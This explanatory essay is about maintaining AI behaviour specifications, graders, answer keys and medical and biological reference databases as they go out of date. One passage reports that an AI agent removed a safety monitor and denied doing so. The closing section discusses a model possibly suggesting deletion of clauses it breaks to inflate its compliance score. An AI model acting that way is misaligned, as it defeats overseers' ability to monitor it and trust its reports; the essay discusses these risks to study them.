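4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a grader that can read the policy rewards answers that follow it.

Suppose a developer lets its chatbot help people find sellers of a herbal supplement. On 1 March a government bans the supplement, and the developer changes the policy to forbid such help. It also has to write new training examples and discard the old ones, which would keep teaching the old policy. The retrained model comes out on 1 June.

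| Date | Published policy | Policy the model learned | Grader's copy | What the model does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Old | Old | Old | Helps | Pass |
| 1 March | New | Old | Old | Helps | Pass, although it breaks the new policy |
| 15 March | New | Old | New | Helps | Fail |
| 1 June | New | New | New | Refuses | Pass |

Engineers who looked for a fault in the training method after the failure on 15 March would waste their time, because the model is doing what they taught it in the winter. If a customer of the developer still had the old policy in its tests in June, the new model would fail those tests for refusing.

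Old models can also stay in use long after their replacements arrive. OpenAI scheduled o3 to leave ChatGPT on 26 August 2026, eight days after that month's update to the Model Spec, but planned no change for developers who use the model through its API. Products built on o3 could keep following an older policy, just as a hospital can keep using an old edition of ICD.

#### Four things with four dates

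Guo and Wolfe's test of the Model Spec has 596 prompts, each with a compliance note that people have to maintain along with the text, the model and the grader. If OpenAI retired a style rule but left its prompt and note in the test, the grader could fail a model for ignoring a rule that no longer existed.

The grader was GPT-5 Thinking. It reads the Model Spec during each test, so it can use a new version immediately, but how it interprets the text comes from its training. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking itself. GPT-5.4 Thinking, about seven months newer, scored 87%, so being closer in age to the text evidently didn't guarantee a higher score. GPT-5 Thinking may follow the document well, or it may favor answers that resemble its own. A second grader from another company would help distinguish these explanations.

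Lag is only one of the reasons OpenAI gives for why its models don't always follow the Model Spec. It also says that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, that training can't cover every situation, and that a model can learn to give the right answers for reasons that later cause it to behave wrongly. Constantin reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The Model Spec already had a rule against lying, so a more up-to-date text would not have prevented the denial.

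### When a model reads the text at the time of use

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for classifying content. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that for each check, a developer gives the model a written policy and the content to classify. The model reasons about how the policy applies and then gives its verdict. Because the policy is part of the input, the developer can change it without retraining the model.

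With the supplement, the developer would replace the policy on 1 March and the classifier would apply the ban to the next message, without a three-month wait. If the classifier and the people who audit it used the same file, they couldn't end up with different versions.

But the edit covers only what someone thought to write. If sellers give the supplement a new trade name in April, the classifier may let the messages through, because the policy lists the old name and the classifier's training ended before the new one existed. Someone has to add the new name to the policy, as someone had to add Equetro to the carbamazepine alert. The edit also doesn't change the chatbot, which will keep trying to help, so users will see blocked replies until the developer retrains it or gives it the new policy to read as well.

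OpenAI acknowledged that reading a policy each time takes extra time and computing power, and that a conventional classifier can be more accurate if the developer has tens of thousands of labelled examples to train it on. Long documents require still more computing power. According to Willison, Claude's constitution is over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as long as the instructions Anthropic publishes for Opus 4.5 to read at the start of a conversation. Reading the whole constitution in each of a million daily conversations would mean processing over 35 billion extra tokens a day, unless Anthropic stored and reused some of that processing.

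Developers combine the two methods. In January 2026, for instance, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt, the text a model reads before the user's first message. An overseer who wants to reproduce a result from that month would need to know the date of the system prompt as well as the model's name.

### Conflicts and gaps that have nothing to do with age

A behaviour document can give bad guidance on the day it comes out. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults. They started with 3,307 values that researchers had identified in Claude's conversations, such as business effectiveness and social equity. They paired the values and used language models to write more than 300,000 requests for which no answer could satisfy both values in a pair. In one, a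 user wants to charge different prices in regions with different incomes.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, then calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores. This would be 0 if all the scores were the same and 3, the highest possible, if half were 0 and half were 6. The models diverged significantly on more than 70,000 requests.

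The four companies trained their models on different documents and may want different behaviour, so divergence between the models doesn't prove that any document is faulty. The more useful test compared five OpenAI models with OpenAI's Model Spec. On the requests that caused the most disagreement, cases in which all five broke the Model Spec were 5 to 13 times as common as on other requests. When every model from a company breaks the same rule, there is good reason to suspect the rule, or at least how it fits with the other rules.

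Some of the faults were conflicts. The Model Spec asks a model to assume that users mean well and also to avoid helping with harm, and these instructions conflict when a request has both an innocent and a dangerous use. Other faults were gaps. One model might refuse a request flatly while another refused and suggested a safe alternative, and the text gave no clear reason to prefer the second. The three models that judged compliance agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.42), so the wording left room for interpretation even for judges that were given the document.

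These findings do not measure staleness, because the study's method could not show whether a fault was new. The conflict between trust and caution would have existed from the start. The lack of rules for agents may have arisen later, because the first Model Spec could have covered the products OpenAI had at the time and become incomplete when the company released a model that could act on a user's computer or spend a user's money.

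Updates can also leave old conflicts in place. Mowshowitz points out that the five new values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. An example in which honesty, care and the user's wishes all favour the same reply won't help a model or a grader when they favour different replies. New clauses can also create conflicts because each one has to fit with all the others, a difficulty XCON's maintainers knew well.

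### Detailed rules or broad principles

OpenAI argues for writing rules down because intelligence doesn't settle disagreements about values. It grants that a capable model could work out many rules for itself in a subject like mathematics, where success can be tested objectively. But if the whole specification were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide for itself where to draw every line, and people would have no written boundary to argue about. With explicit rules, a company that wants to move a boundary has to change the text.

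Rules also suit the conditions in which models work, because a chatbot rarely knows who a user is or what the user will do with an answer. Even if it could reason its way to a sensible decision in each case, it might give similar people different answers, and a rule reduces that variation. Rules are also much easier to check. Anyone can see whether HaikuBot sent one haiku or three, but two careful graders could disagree about whether a reply showed enough care.

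The best argument against relying on rules is that a model can learn something broader than the rule it is trained on. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) accepts that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. But a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this is no use to the person, might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to understand the reasons for its guidance, so that it can apply them to situations nobody foresaw.

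The record so far partly supports the idea that detailed rules age faster. OpenAI first discarded instructions about showing work and formatting replies, while keeping its general commitment to honesty. But it also kept its absolute prohibitions, some of which are quite specific, such as the ban on helping to build biological weapons. A rule seems to age quickly when it depends on something that changes quickly, such as a weakness of current models or the layout of a chat window.

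Principles need upkeep too, though it's harder to see. The new Model Spec requires models to follow relevant social norms. If a norm changes, that sentence needs no edit, but the model has to learn about the change. Its information comes largely from training data that gets older, so the upkeep moves from the document to the model. A new model or grader might also interpret "care" differently from its predecessor. Behaviour and verdicts could then shift while the text stayed the same, much as some SNOMED CT codes kept their numbers while their meanings changed.

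Principles have a serious drawback for oversight. Someone can find, date and delete an outdated rule, but an outdated interpretation of a principle doesn't appear in the change log. Developers who rely on principles could partly compensate by keeping a fixed set of difficult cases with agreed answers and rerunning them for every new model and grader, although they would then need to maintain the cases.

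Both companies combine rules with judgement. Anthropic has its absolute prohibitions, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* emphasises good judgement in situations that a model's instructions don't address. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast between the two approaches has, if anything, widened despite OpenAI's five values. He still sees the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules about actions, while the constitution concentrates on character.

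### What a mathematical proof could guarantee

A more ambitious proposal would replace prose with mathematics. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI will meet the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes.

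Everything depends on that last condition. Take an invented warehouse robot whose specification is that it must never hit a person while it is moving. The world model states that people walk at up to 2 metres per second, that the robot's sensors see 5 metres ahead, that it takes 0.25 seconds to react, and that its brakes slow it by 4 metres per second every second. If a person walks straight towards the robot, the distance it needs at speed v with braking a is:

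distance needed = v²/(2a) + 0.25v + 2(v/a + 0.25)

The first term is how far the robot travels while braking, the second is how far it travels before it reacts, and the third is how far the person walks in the meantime. At 3 metres per second, the total is 1.125 + 0.75 + 2, or about 3.9 metres, and the robot can see 5 metres, so the proof succeeds.

Then the warehouse polishes its floor, and the brakes slow the robot by only 1.5 metres per second every second. The distance needed rises to 3 + 0.75 + 4.5 = 8.25 metres, so the robot can now hit someone. Nobody has changed the robot, the specification or the proof, and a computer that rechecked the proof would find no error, because the proof is still correct for the old floor.

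Critics have raised this problem for AI in general. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, and that guarantees about a real system would require continuing physical inspection. The most worrying dangers, such as those involving biology or human behaviour, are among the hardest to model. On this view, the world model that a proof relies on is another reference that must be maintained by hand, which is very demanding work.

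Proponents reply that a world model can be cautious without being exact. The robot's designers could assume a range of braking figures, from 1 to 4, instead of a single one. The highest safe speed is then 1.5 metres per second, at which the robot needs exactly 5 metres to stop in the worst case. The new proof holds on the polished floor, where the braking figure of 1.5 is within the range, but the robot moves at half its former speed. Wider assumptions go out of date less often but reduce performance more.

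They also propose checking the world model while the system runs. The robot could measure its braking whenever it slowed down, and switch to a simpler, safer mode if the result fell outside the assumed range. This works well for anything the designers thought to measure. It would detect an oil spill if the robot first braked gently at the edge, but not if the first hard stop happened in the middle. It also wouldn't detect that staff had started using scooters unless something measured their speed.

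ARIA, a British government research agency, has backed this approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. It concentrates on settings with clear limits, such as electricity grids, where engineers already have good models. AI systems have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so as of 2026 the verifier looks like the easiest of the three parts to supply. However, better proof-writing doesn't show whether the assumptions in the world model still hold.

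Proofs are much harder for chatbots. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a mathematical definition of harm and a model of what people do with what they read. OpenAI still measures compliance with its Model Spec by sampling responses to two or three prompts per clause, which can show that a model usually follows a rule but can't rule out exceptions.

The October 2026 Model Spec includes a root-level rule that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when there are signs of a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. OpenAI added the rule because an AI agent may wrongly conclude that it is in a simulation and that its actions have no consequences. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects and thinks it should cover all the effects of the model's actions.

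## What upkeep costs and what can reduce it

Every reference described so far, from a list of drug codes to the world model behind a proof, needs people to compare it with the world and correct it. The yearly work has two parts, checking entries and changing some of them:

yearly hours = entries × (checks per year × hours per check + share changed per year × hours per change)

There are few good figures for this formula. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, call cost analysis "notoriously missing in the literature" on the software that advises doctors. In the Spanish study of clinical recommendations, however, the researchers recorded their hours, and 43 people spent 1,170.9 hours checking which recommendations in four guidelines needed an update.

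That averages 4.7 hours for each of the 249 recommendations. This is a low estimate because the final stage, in which experts judged the new studies, covered only the sample of 113. Dividing the total by 113 gives 10.4 hours, which is too high because the earlier stages covered all 249.

At 4.7 hours per check, checking a reference with 10,000 such entries once a year would take about 47,000 hours, or some 28 full-time staff. If 6.7% of the entries went stale each year, as in the Spanish sample, and each rewrite took 20 hours (an invented figure), the rewriting would take another eight people. A yearly check might be quicker than the Spanish one, which had to cover about four years of new studies at once.

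Short factual entries take far less work to keep current than medical guidelines. If two people each needed five minutes to confirm an answer, such as which country is the most populous, checking 10,000 answers once a year would take about 1,700 hours, or one full-time job. Cost is therefore a weaker excuse for a developer with an outdated factual answer key than for a medical society with an outdated guideline.

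For XCON, most of the work was in making changes rather than finding which rules needed them, because DEC could tell that from new products and factory errors. If each change took four hours, again an invented figure, the roughly 3,100 changes a year would have kept seven people busy.

### What curators and editors cost

Biologists have unusually detailed figures on upkeep costs because funders have questioned whether to keep paying for their databases. Karp (2016), in *How much does curation cost?*, calculated the cost for EcoCyc, an *E. coli* database that his own group works on. Over five years, its curators added information from 9,606 publications at a cost of 2.1 million dollars, or 219 dollars per publication. These figures exclude software, the website and quality assurance. Some of the curators worked outside the United States, and Karp estimates that the cost would have been about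 320 dollars per publication at American rates.

Karp compares the 219 dollars with the 250,000 dollars he assumes the research behind a typical publication costs. Curation adds 0.088% to that, about a tenth of the cost of a scientist's daily five-minute coffee break. This is a good argument that society can afford curation, but the people who pay for a database don't usually control the research budget. The figure also measures the cost of adding new findings, not the cost of rereading what curators entered ten years ago.

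Gabella, Durinx and Appel (2018), in *Funding knowledgebases*, put the total budget of UniProt, a major protein database, at about 15 million euros a year. Its curators read or evaluate 50,000 to 70,000 papers annually and fully curate about 8,000. That is about 1,875 euros per curated paper, nearly ten times Karp's figure. The budget pays for everything UniProt does, so the comparison mainly shows how much running a database can cost beyond its curators' reading.

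The time per article also varies with its content. *A CTD–Pfizer collaboration* describes a project in which curators recorded links between drugs and diseases. In a trial, they needed 4.2 minutes per article, compared with about 20 for their usual articles, which had more to record about genes. The plan was for five full-time curators to process about 100,000 articles in a year. At the usual pace, that would have required nearly five times as many people.

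SNOMED CT is too large for its owner to review every entry each year. SNOMED International's *2022 Annual Report* lists a staff of 50. If they all did nothing but review concepts, each of the roughly 378,000 concepts would get about 13 minutes a year. Spending 4.7 hours a year on each concept would take more than 1,000 people. A concept such as bacterial sepsis needs less checking than advice on how to treat it, but the gap between the current staff and 1,000 people is wide enough to explain why faults can survive for years.

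According to SNOMED International's *2023 annual report*, the organisation had an income of 13.2 million dollars that year and spent about 13.8 million, including administration. That spending comes to roughly 37 dollars per concept. It doesn't include the work of the national bodies that adapt SNOMED CT for their own countries, or of the hospitals that have to update their value sets after each release.

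### Why Cyc's costs are mostly building costs

People often cite Cyc, the common-sense knowledge base, as proof that hand-written knowledge is too expensive. Doug Lenat, who led the project, and Marcus report in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) that writing Cyc's tens of millions of statements took 2,000 person-years over four decades. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total at 30 million rules and 200 million dollars.

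By those numbers, each rule took about seven minutes and cost less than seven dollars. *CYC*, an earlier account, reports about a million hand-written statements after a hundred person-years, or about ten minutes each. Cyc was expensive because it needed so many rules. Most of the work must have gone into building it, since a typical entry, such as that a horse has one head, doesn't need to be rechecked each year.

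The project also shows how to keep the number of entries down. It would have taken on the order of 100 million rules to state separately, for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, that nothing belongs to both. Cyc's staff instead linked Cyc to the standard biological classification and wrote one rule, which assumes that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other. One rule needs less upkeep than millions, but a mistake in such a general rule affects far more answers.

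Lenat and Marcus say that larger teams generally produced less in total, because their work was less coherent and passed through more layers of management. An organisation that finds it needs 28 curators may therefore get less work than it expects from hiring that many.

Liu calls Cyc a failure because it never showed general intelligence. That is a judgement about what the rules could achieve, and we can infer little from it about how much work it takes to keep a modest reference up to date.

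### Who does the work, and what happens when the money stops

If an institution doesn't provide for the upkeep of a specification, the people who use it often end up doing the work. City of Hope, an American cancer centre, estimated that it needed 15 to 18 new sets of standard treatment orders every month to keep up with new drugs and new uses for old ones. *Teams, Tools, Processes and Resources to Manage Oncologic Clinical Decision Support* describes how doctors and pharmacists had been building missing order sets for individual patients. They concentrated on the cancer drugs and sometimes left out emergency medicines, standard anti-nausea treatment or patient education visits.

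Relying on volunteers is even cheaper, but few may contribute. The Genome Sequence Database gave scientists a tool for adding their own notes on DNA sequences. Few used it, and *Crowd-sourcing and author submission as alternatives to professional curation* lists this as one reason the database closed. The same article reports that American grants for EcoCyc and a related group of databases had been cut by 18% and 27% at their latest renewals.

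Research grants are a poor way to fund upkeep. Gabella and colleagues explain that grants last three to five years and favor novelty, so a database has to compete with new research for money and may add features that raise its costs in order to fund its ordinary work. They cite a survey of 153 databases from around 2000, of which 68% had funding for only one to five more years. Fifteen years later, 76% of the 153 were no longer maintained.

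In July 2018 the US National Guideline Clearinghouse, a free public collection of guideline summaries, went offline because AHRQ, the government agency behind it, no longer had funding for it. Doctors could still get the guidelines from the societies that wrote them, but they no longer had one place to compare them. They also lost a filter against old guidelines, since the Clearinghouse accepted only those that their publishers had produced or reviewed within the previous five years. ECRI, the nonprofit that had run the site for the government, opened a replacement later that year.

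When a website closes, its users can tell that upkeep has stopped. A reference that stays online without maintenance is more dangerous for an overseer because it looks the same as before. At the Spanish rate of decay, 29% of its entries would be stale after five years. When Gabella and colleagues described TRANSFAC, a database about the proteins that switch genes on and off, paying subscribers got regular updates, but the free public version dated from 2005. A researcher who tested a model against the free version at that time would have been using answers more than a decade old.

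Charging users can fund upkeep. TAIR, a database about the plant *Arabidopsis*, lost its main government grant in 2013, and its curators set up a nonprofit that sells subscriptions. Gabella and colleagues prefer that research funders set aside a fixed share of their grants, and they estimate that under 1% would cover all the core databases in the life sciences. Most references for checking AI models have neither kind of funding.

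A cheaper reference can be better in some respects. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes a hospital that replaced the drug knowledge base behind its prescription warnings with a less expensive one. The new product was updated weekly instead of monthly, but it covered fewer drugs and gave no warnings about duplicate prescriptions.

### Expiry dates and owners

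An expiry date is a simple way to stop an entry from being forgotten. *Sex differences in drugs* describes a Swedish knowledge base on how almost 300 drug substances affect women and men differently. The editors revise every document at least once every four years. They make critical updates immediately and give new drugs on the Swedish market priority over routine revision.

Revising each document every four years means revising about 75 a year, which a small team can manage. Without the urgent updates, about 13% of the documents would be stale on an average day if they went stale at the Spanish rate. An expiry date limits how long an entry can stay stale, but somebody still has to notice important changes between revisions.

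Each entry also needs an owner to review it and a deputy to cover for the owner. The flu alert in Oregon stayed off for two years because the analyst responsible was on leave. The maintainers should decide in advance what happens to an entry that nobody reviews in time. For an answer key, the safest rule is probably to leave expired questions out of the score until someone has checked them.

Some entries won't expire if the writer includes a date. "China had the largest population in 2015" will stay true, while "China has the largest population" has become false. When a new statement contradicts an old one, Cyc's editors can record the years in which each was true. Dated facts are useful for judging old records, but an overseer checking whether a model is up to date still needs an entry for the current year.

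Checking an edit can take longer than making it. *Multidisciplinary Development and Initial Validation of a Clinical Knowledge Base* describes a set of rules for advising people with chronic lung disease. The developers propose updating the rules every one or two years, using an editor that makes new rules easy to install. But they also want to restrict editing to a few people and repeat the internal validation after every major update. QMR's team also reran its old test cases to check its changes. Any estimate of the time a change takes should include such tests.

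### Checking fast-changing topics more often

Reviewing every entry on the same schedule wastes effort on entries that rarely change. Suppose 2,000 of a reference's 10,000 entries go stale at a rate of 0.32 a year and the other 8,000 at 0.02. If the staff can make 5,000 checks a year, they could check every entry once every two years, or check the entries that go stale quickly more often and the rest less often.

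The fast entries change 16 times as fast as the slow ones, but they should get only four times as many checks. If staff check an entry f times a year, the chance that it is stale on an average day is roughly λ/(2f), where λ is its rate of decay. An extra check each year lowers that chance by an amount roughly proportional to λ/f², so each additional check helps less than the one before. Staff get the most from their time when an extra check would help equally in both groups, which happens when f is proportional to the square root of λ.

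| Schedule | Fast entries checked every | Slow entries checked every | Stale fast entries | Stale slow entries | Total stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all | 24 months | 24 months | 523 | 158 | 681 |
| Adjusted for speed | 10 months | 38 months | 235 | 251 | 486 |

The same number of checks leaves 29% fewer stale entries. An overseer might also prioritize entries where a mistake would do the most harm.

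This works only if the maintainers can tell which entries are likely to change. In the Spanish study, neither the topic nor the strength of a recommendation predicted whether it needed an update. The number of new studies was a better clue, since 18 of the 25 outdated recommendations had more than the median number. But the researchers had to search the literature to count those studies, and the number wasn't clearly related to how long recommendations stayed current.

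### Lists that update themselves

SNOMED International's *Terminology Change Management* recommends defining the lists behind data-entry screens with a query, such as "appendicitis and everything under it", instead of a fixed set of codes, because a query reduces manual upkeep.

Some people object to lists that change automatically in systems that affect patients. In *Using SNOMED CT term bindings and missing “substrate” information*, borut.jures (2024) started a discussion of the problem among people who work with openEHR, a set of open standards for health records. One participant argued for fixed lists in high-risk software, because a new concept could interfere with a rule without anyone having approved it. Another replied with the example of a hospital that replaces "appendicitis" on its data-entry screen with "acute appendicitis" and "chronic appendicitis". An alert that looks only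 for the original code would stop working, but one that uses a query would find both new codes.

Their discussion pointed to a sensible compromise in which a query generates a proposed list and a person approves it. The list then stays unchanged until the next review. SNOMED International describes a way to compare releases in which the maintainer runs the same query on the old and new ones and reads only the concepts that appear in one result but not the other. If a list of 200 concepts gained nine and lost three, the maintainer would have to read 12 entries instead of 209.

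A query can still bring in something irrelevant, like the varenicline nasal spray, or miss withdrawn codes in old records. It also relies on the terminology's editors to put each concept in the right category.

Participants in the same discussion ran a check on openEHR's shared templates and found seven withdrawn codes. One of them, for the abdomen and pelvis, had six possible replacements. They also found two codes that had never existed, because someone had left off the first digit of each. An automatic check is good at finding such faults, but a person had to choose among the six replacements.

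### Knowing which rules use a code

The people who changed Boston's code for amiodarone needed to know that an alert depended on it. A program could have searched every rule and indexed the codes it mentions, so that anyone about to change code 40 would have seen the thyroid alert listed beside it. SNOMED International suggests using its change data in this way, to search a hospital's templates, queries and records for codes that a new release affects.

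Such an index takes little work to maintain because software can rebuild it whenever a rule changes. It wouldn't have prevented the carbamazepine alert's failure, though, because no rule mentioned the new brand, Equetro. To catch that, the index would need to record what each list was meant to cover, such as "all forms of carbamazepine", so that someone would check the list when a new form arrived. Monitoring alert counts can help catch failures the index misses.

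The same method would suit OpenAI's test of its Model Spec. If each of the 596 compliance notes were labeled with the clause it came from, an employee who edited a clause could find the notes that needed review without rereading them all.

### Living guidelines

Searching for new evidence every week, as NICE's staff did for COVID-19, takes about as much total reading as a review every three years, because searching more often doesn't increase the number of studies published. The Spanish team's 39,136 references amount to roughly 190 a week for four guidelines. At the team's average pace of 52 seconds each, the first screening would take less than three hours a week.

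The extra cost comes from the work that follows, including convening experts, publishing each change and getting users to adopt it. A hospital that updates its software twice a year gains little from advice that changes every week. Living guidelines also need a standing team, which can run out of money or interest before it delivers the frequent updates it promised, as with the 13 living COVID-19 reviews that Cochrane never updated. Living guidelines suit urgent subjects with a steady flow of new evidence better than subjects where nothing important appears for years.

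### Sharing the work among specialists

No central team can know every subject well enough to notice what has changed. Geissbuhler and Miller (1999), in *Distributing knowledge maintenance for clinical decision-support systems*, proposed a "knowledge library" for a large academic hospital, in which people with the relevant expertise maintain each part. Ripple-down rules achieve something similar by letting pathologists correct the comments they read every day.

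SNOMED International consults groups of clinicians. After its eye-care group reached a consensus, it withdrew "acute angle-closure glaucoma" and its subtypes in favour of "acute angle closure", the term that international eye guidelines use. An editor without training in ophthalmology might not have known that the old name had become a problem.

Organisations can also share the work of upkeep. *Shared resources, shared costs* (Orchard and Hermjakob, 2015) describes biological databases that divide up curation and use common software, which avoids paying several teams to build the same tools. Sharing also makes the data more likely to survive if a partner loses its funding. AI developers could share the upkeep of factual answer keys in the same way, since none of them has much to gain from errors in facts such as population figures.

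Groups that divide the work have to coordinate, because they may define the same term differently or make changes that break each other's parts. A mistake in a shared reference also spreads to everyone who uses it, so some duplication is worth the extra work.

### Language models as curators

Language models could reduce the hours in almost every part of the formula. In the Spanish study, doing a first screening of the references and matching them to recommendations took 566.5 hours, nearly half the total, and only 2.4% of the references were relevant. If a model did all this work perfectly, the time per recommendation would fall from 4.7 hours to 2.4. The remaining time includes the expert judgements, on which even the Spanish specialists often disagreed.

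Suppose a model screening the references keeps 95% of the 951 relevant ones and wrongly keeps 5% of the rest. People would then read about 2,800 references instead of 39,136, and the model would miss 48 relevant ones. Most of those 48 probably wouldn't matter, because only about a tenth of the relevant references in the Spanish sample were important enough to trigger an update.

Those 48 mistakes would be hard to find, however, because they are scattered among more than 36,000 rejected references. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one, and more than a quarter of such samples would contain none. A better test is to include studies that experts already know are important and check whether the model keeps them.

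According to *Biocuration* (2018), text-mining programs were not yet accurate enough to replace curators. Language models have improved greatly since then, and SNOMED International now lists adopting AI across the organisation among its future developments (*2025 Annual Report Captures Key Activities and Achievements*, 2026).

#### Proposing changes is safer than making them

One AI curator, the program that Jiang and colleagues used to look up current answers, was about 90% accurate. Suppose maintainers run a program of that accuracy on an answer key with 1,000 entries, 80 of them stale. It would find the right answer for 72 of the stale entries but give wrong answers for 92 of the 920 correct ones.

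| What the maintainers do | Entries that people check | Wrong entries afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the key alone | 0 | 80 |
| Accept every change the program proposes | 0 | 100 |
| Check each proposed change against a source | 164–172 | 0–8 |

If they accept every proposal, the key gets worse, even though the program is right nine times out of ten. If they check the proposals first, they remove at least nine-tenths of the stale answers while reading about a sixth of the key. The last row gives ranges because the program may repeat the old answer for some or all of the eight stale entries it gets wrong. When it does, it proposes no change, so nobody checks the entry.

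These figures assume that reviewers never make mistakes. If they approved a fifth of the 92 bad changes, they would add about 18 errors, and the overall result would still be a large improvement. But a reviewer who has approved a hundred good suggestions in a row may stop reading closely, and this is more likely when the programs making the suggestions are more accurate.

In WiNELL, a 2025 research system for updating Wikipedia, AI agents search the web for new facts about an article's subject and draft edits that human editors can review.

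*A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes using a model, DeepSeek-Flash, to build a medical knowledge base from 142 publications. The team split the texts into 1,294 passages and told the model to extract only what each passage stated. People reviewed the results before adding them. The team linked every statement to its passage and kept both statements where publications disagreed.

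The same model then answered 80 questions with and without the knowledge base. Three clinicians, who didn't know which answers had used it, rated their accuracy at an average of 3.05 out of 5 with the knowledge base and 2.02 without it. They found unsupported statements in 11 of 78 answers produced without the knowledge base and in none produced with it.

This is good evidence that checked, traceable knowledge can make a model's answers more reliable. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge base was complete, because the researchers wrote the questions from the same 142 publications they had used to build it. The test could not have included a question about a treatment that none of those publications mentioned.

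### When a model helps to write its own standard

Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues (2014) point out in *Curation accuracy of model organism databases* that researchers often test new algorithms against human-curated databases. These tests are imperfect because the databases contain errors (Karp cites an estimated rate of 1.4% for EcoCyc), but the curators' mistakes are largely unrelated to the algorithm's. If curators start adding the algorithm's output to the database, later tests will partly measure how closely the algorithm matches its own earlier output.

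Having a different model from the same family maintain the key may not help much. Suppose that, out of 1,000 facts, the tested model and the model maintaining the key each get 50 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong about only two or three facts. If the models learned from similar texts and shared 30 mistakes, up to 30 of the tested model's 50 errors would count as correct answers.

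Human approval alone doesn't solve this, because reviewers who see only the proposed changes will miss stale entries that the model treats as correct. They also need to check a random sample of the other entries against sources that no model wrote, such as national statistics office data for a population figure or the regulator's own register for a drug approval.

The source has to be actually independent. Five websites that copied the same outdated page count as one source, and an article that a language model wrote last month may repeat what the model learned two years ago. If the key's audit trail also showed which entries each model had written, testers could score a model twice, once on the whole key and once without the entries that model or a closely related one had written. A large gap between the two scores would be a reason to investigate.

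Behaviour specifications are harder to protect because no statistics office can say how a model should behave. If a model often breaks a clause and suggests deleting it as outdated, the suggestion might be sound, or it might only raise the model's compliance score. Jack Myers demanded published evidence before changing a disease profile in INTERNIST-1. A developer could likewise require an outside reason for removing a clause, such as a new law or a discontinued product, and have someone who isn't responsible for the model's score decide whether that reason is good enough.
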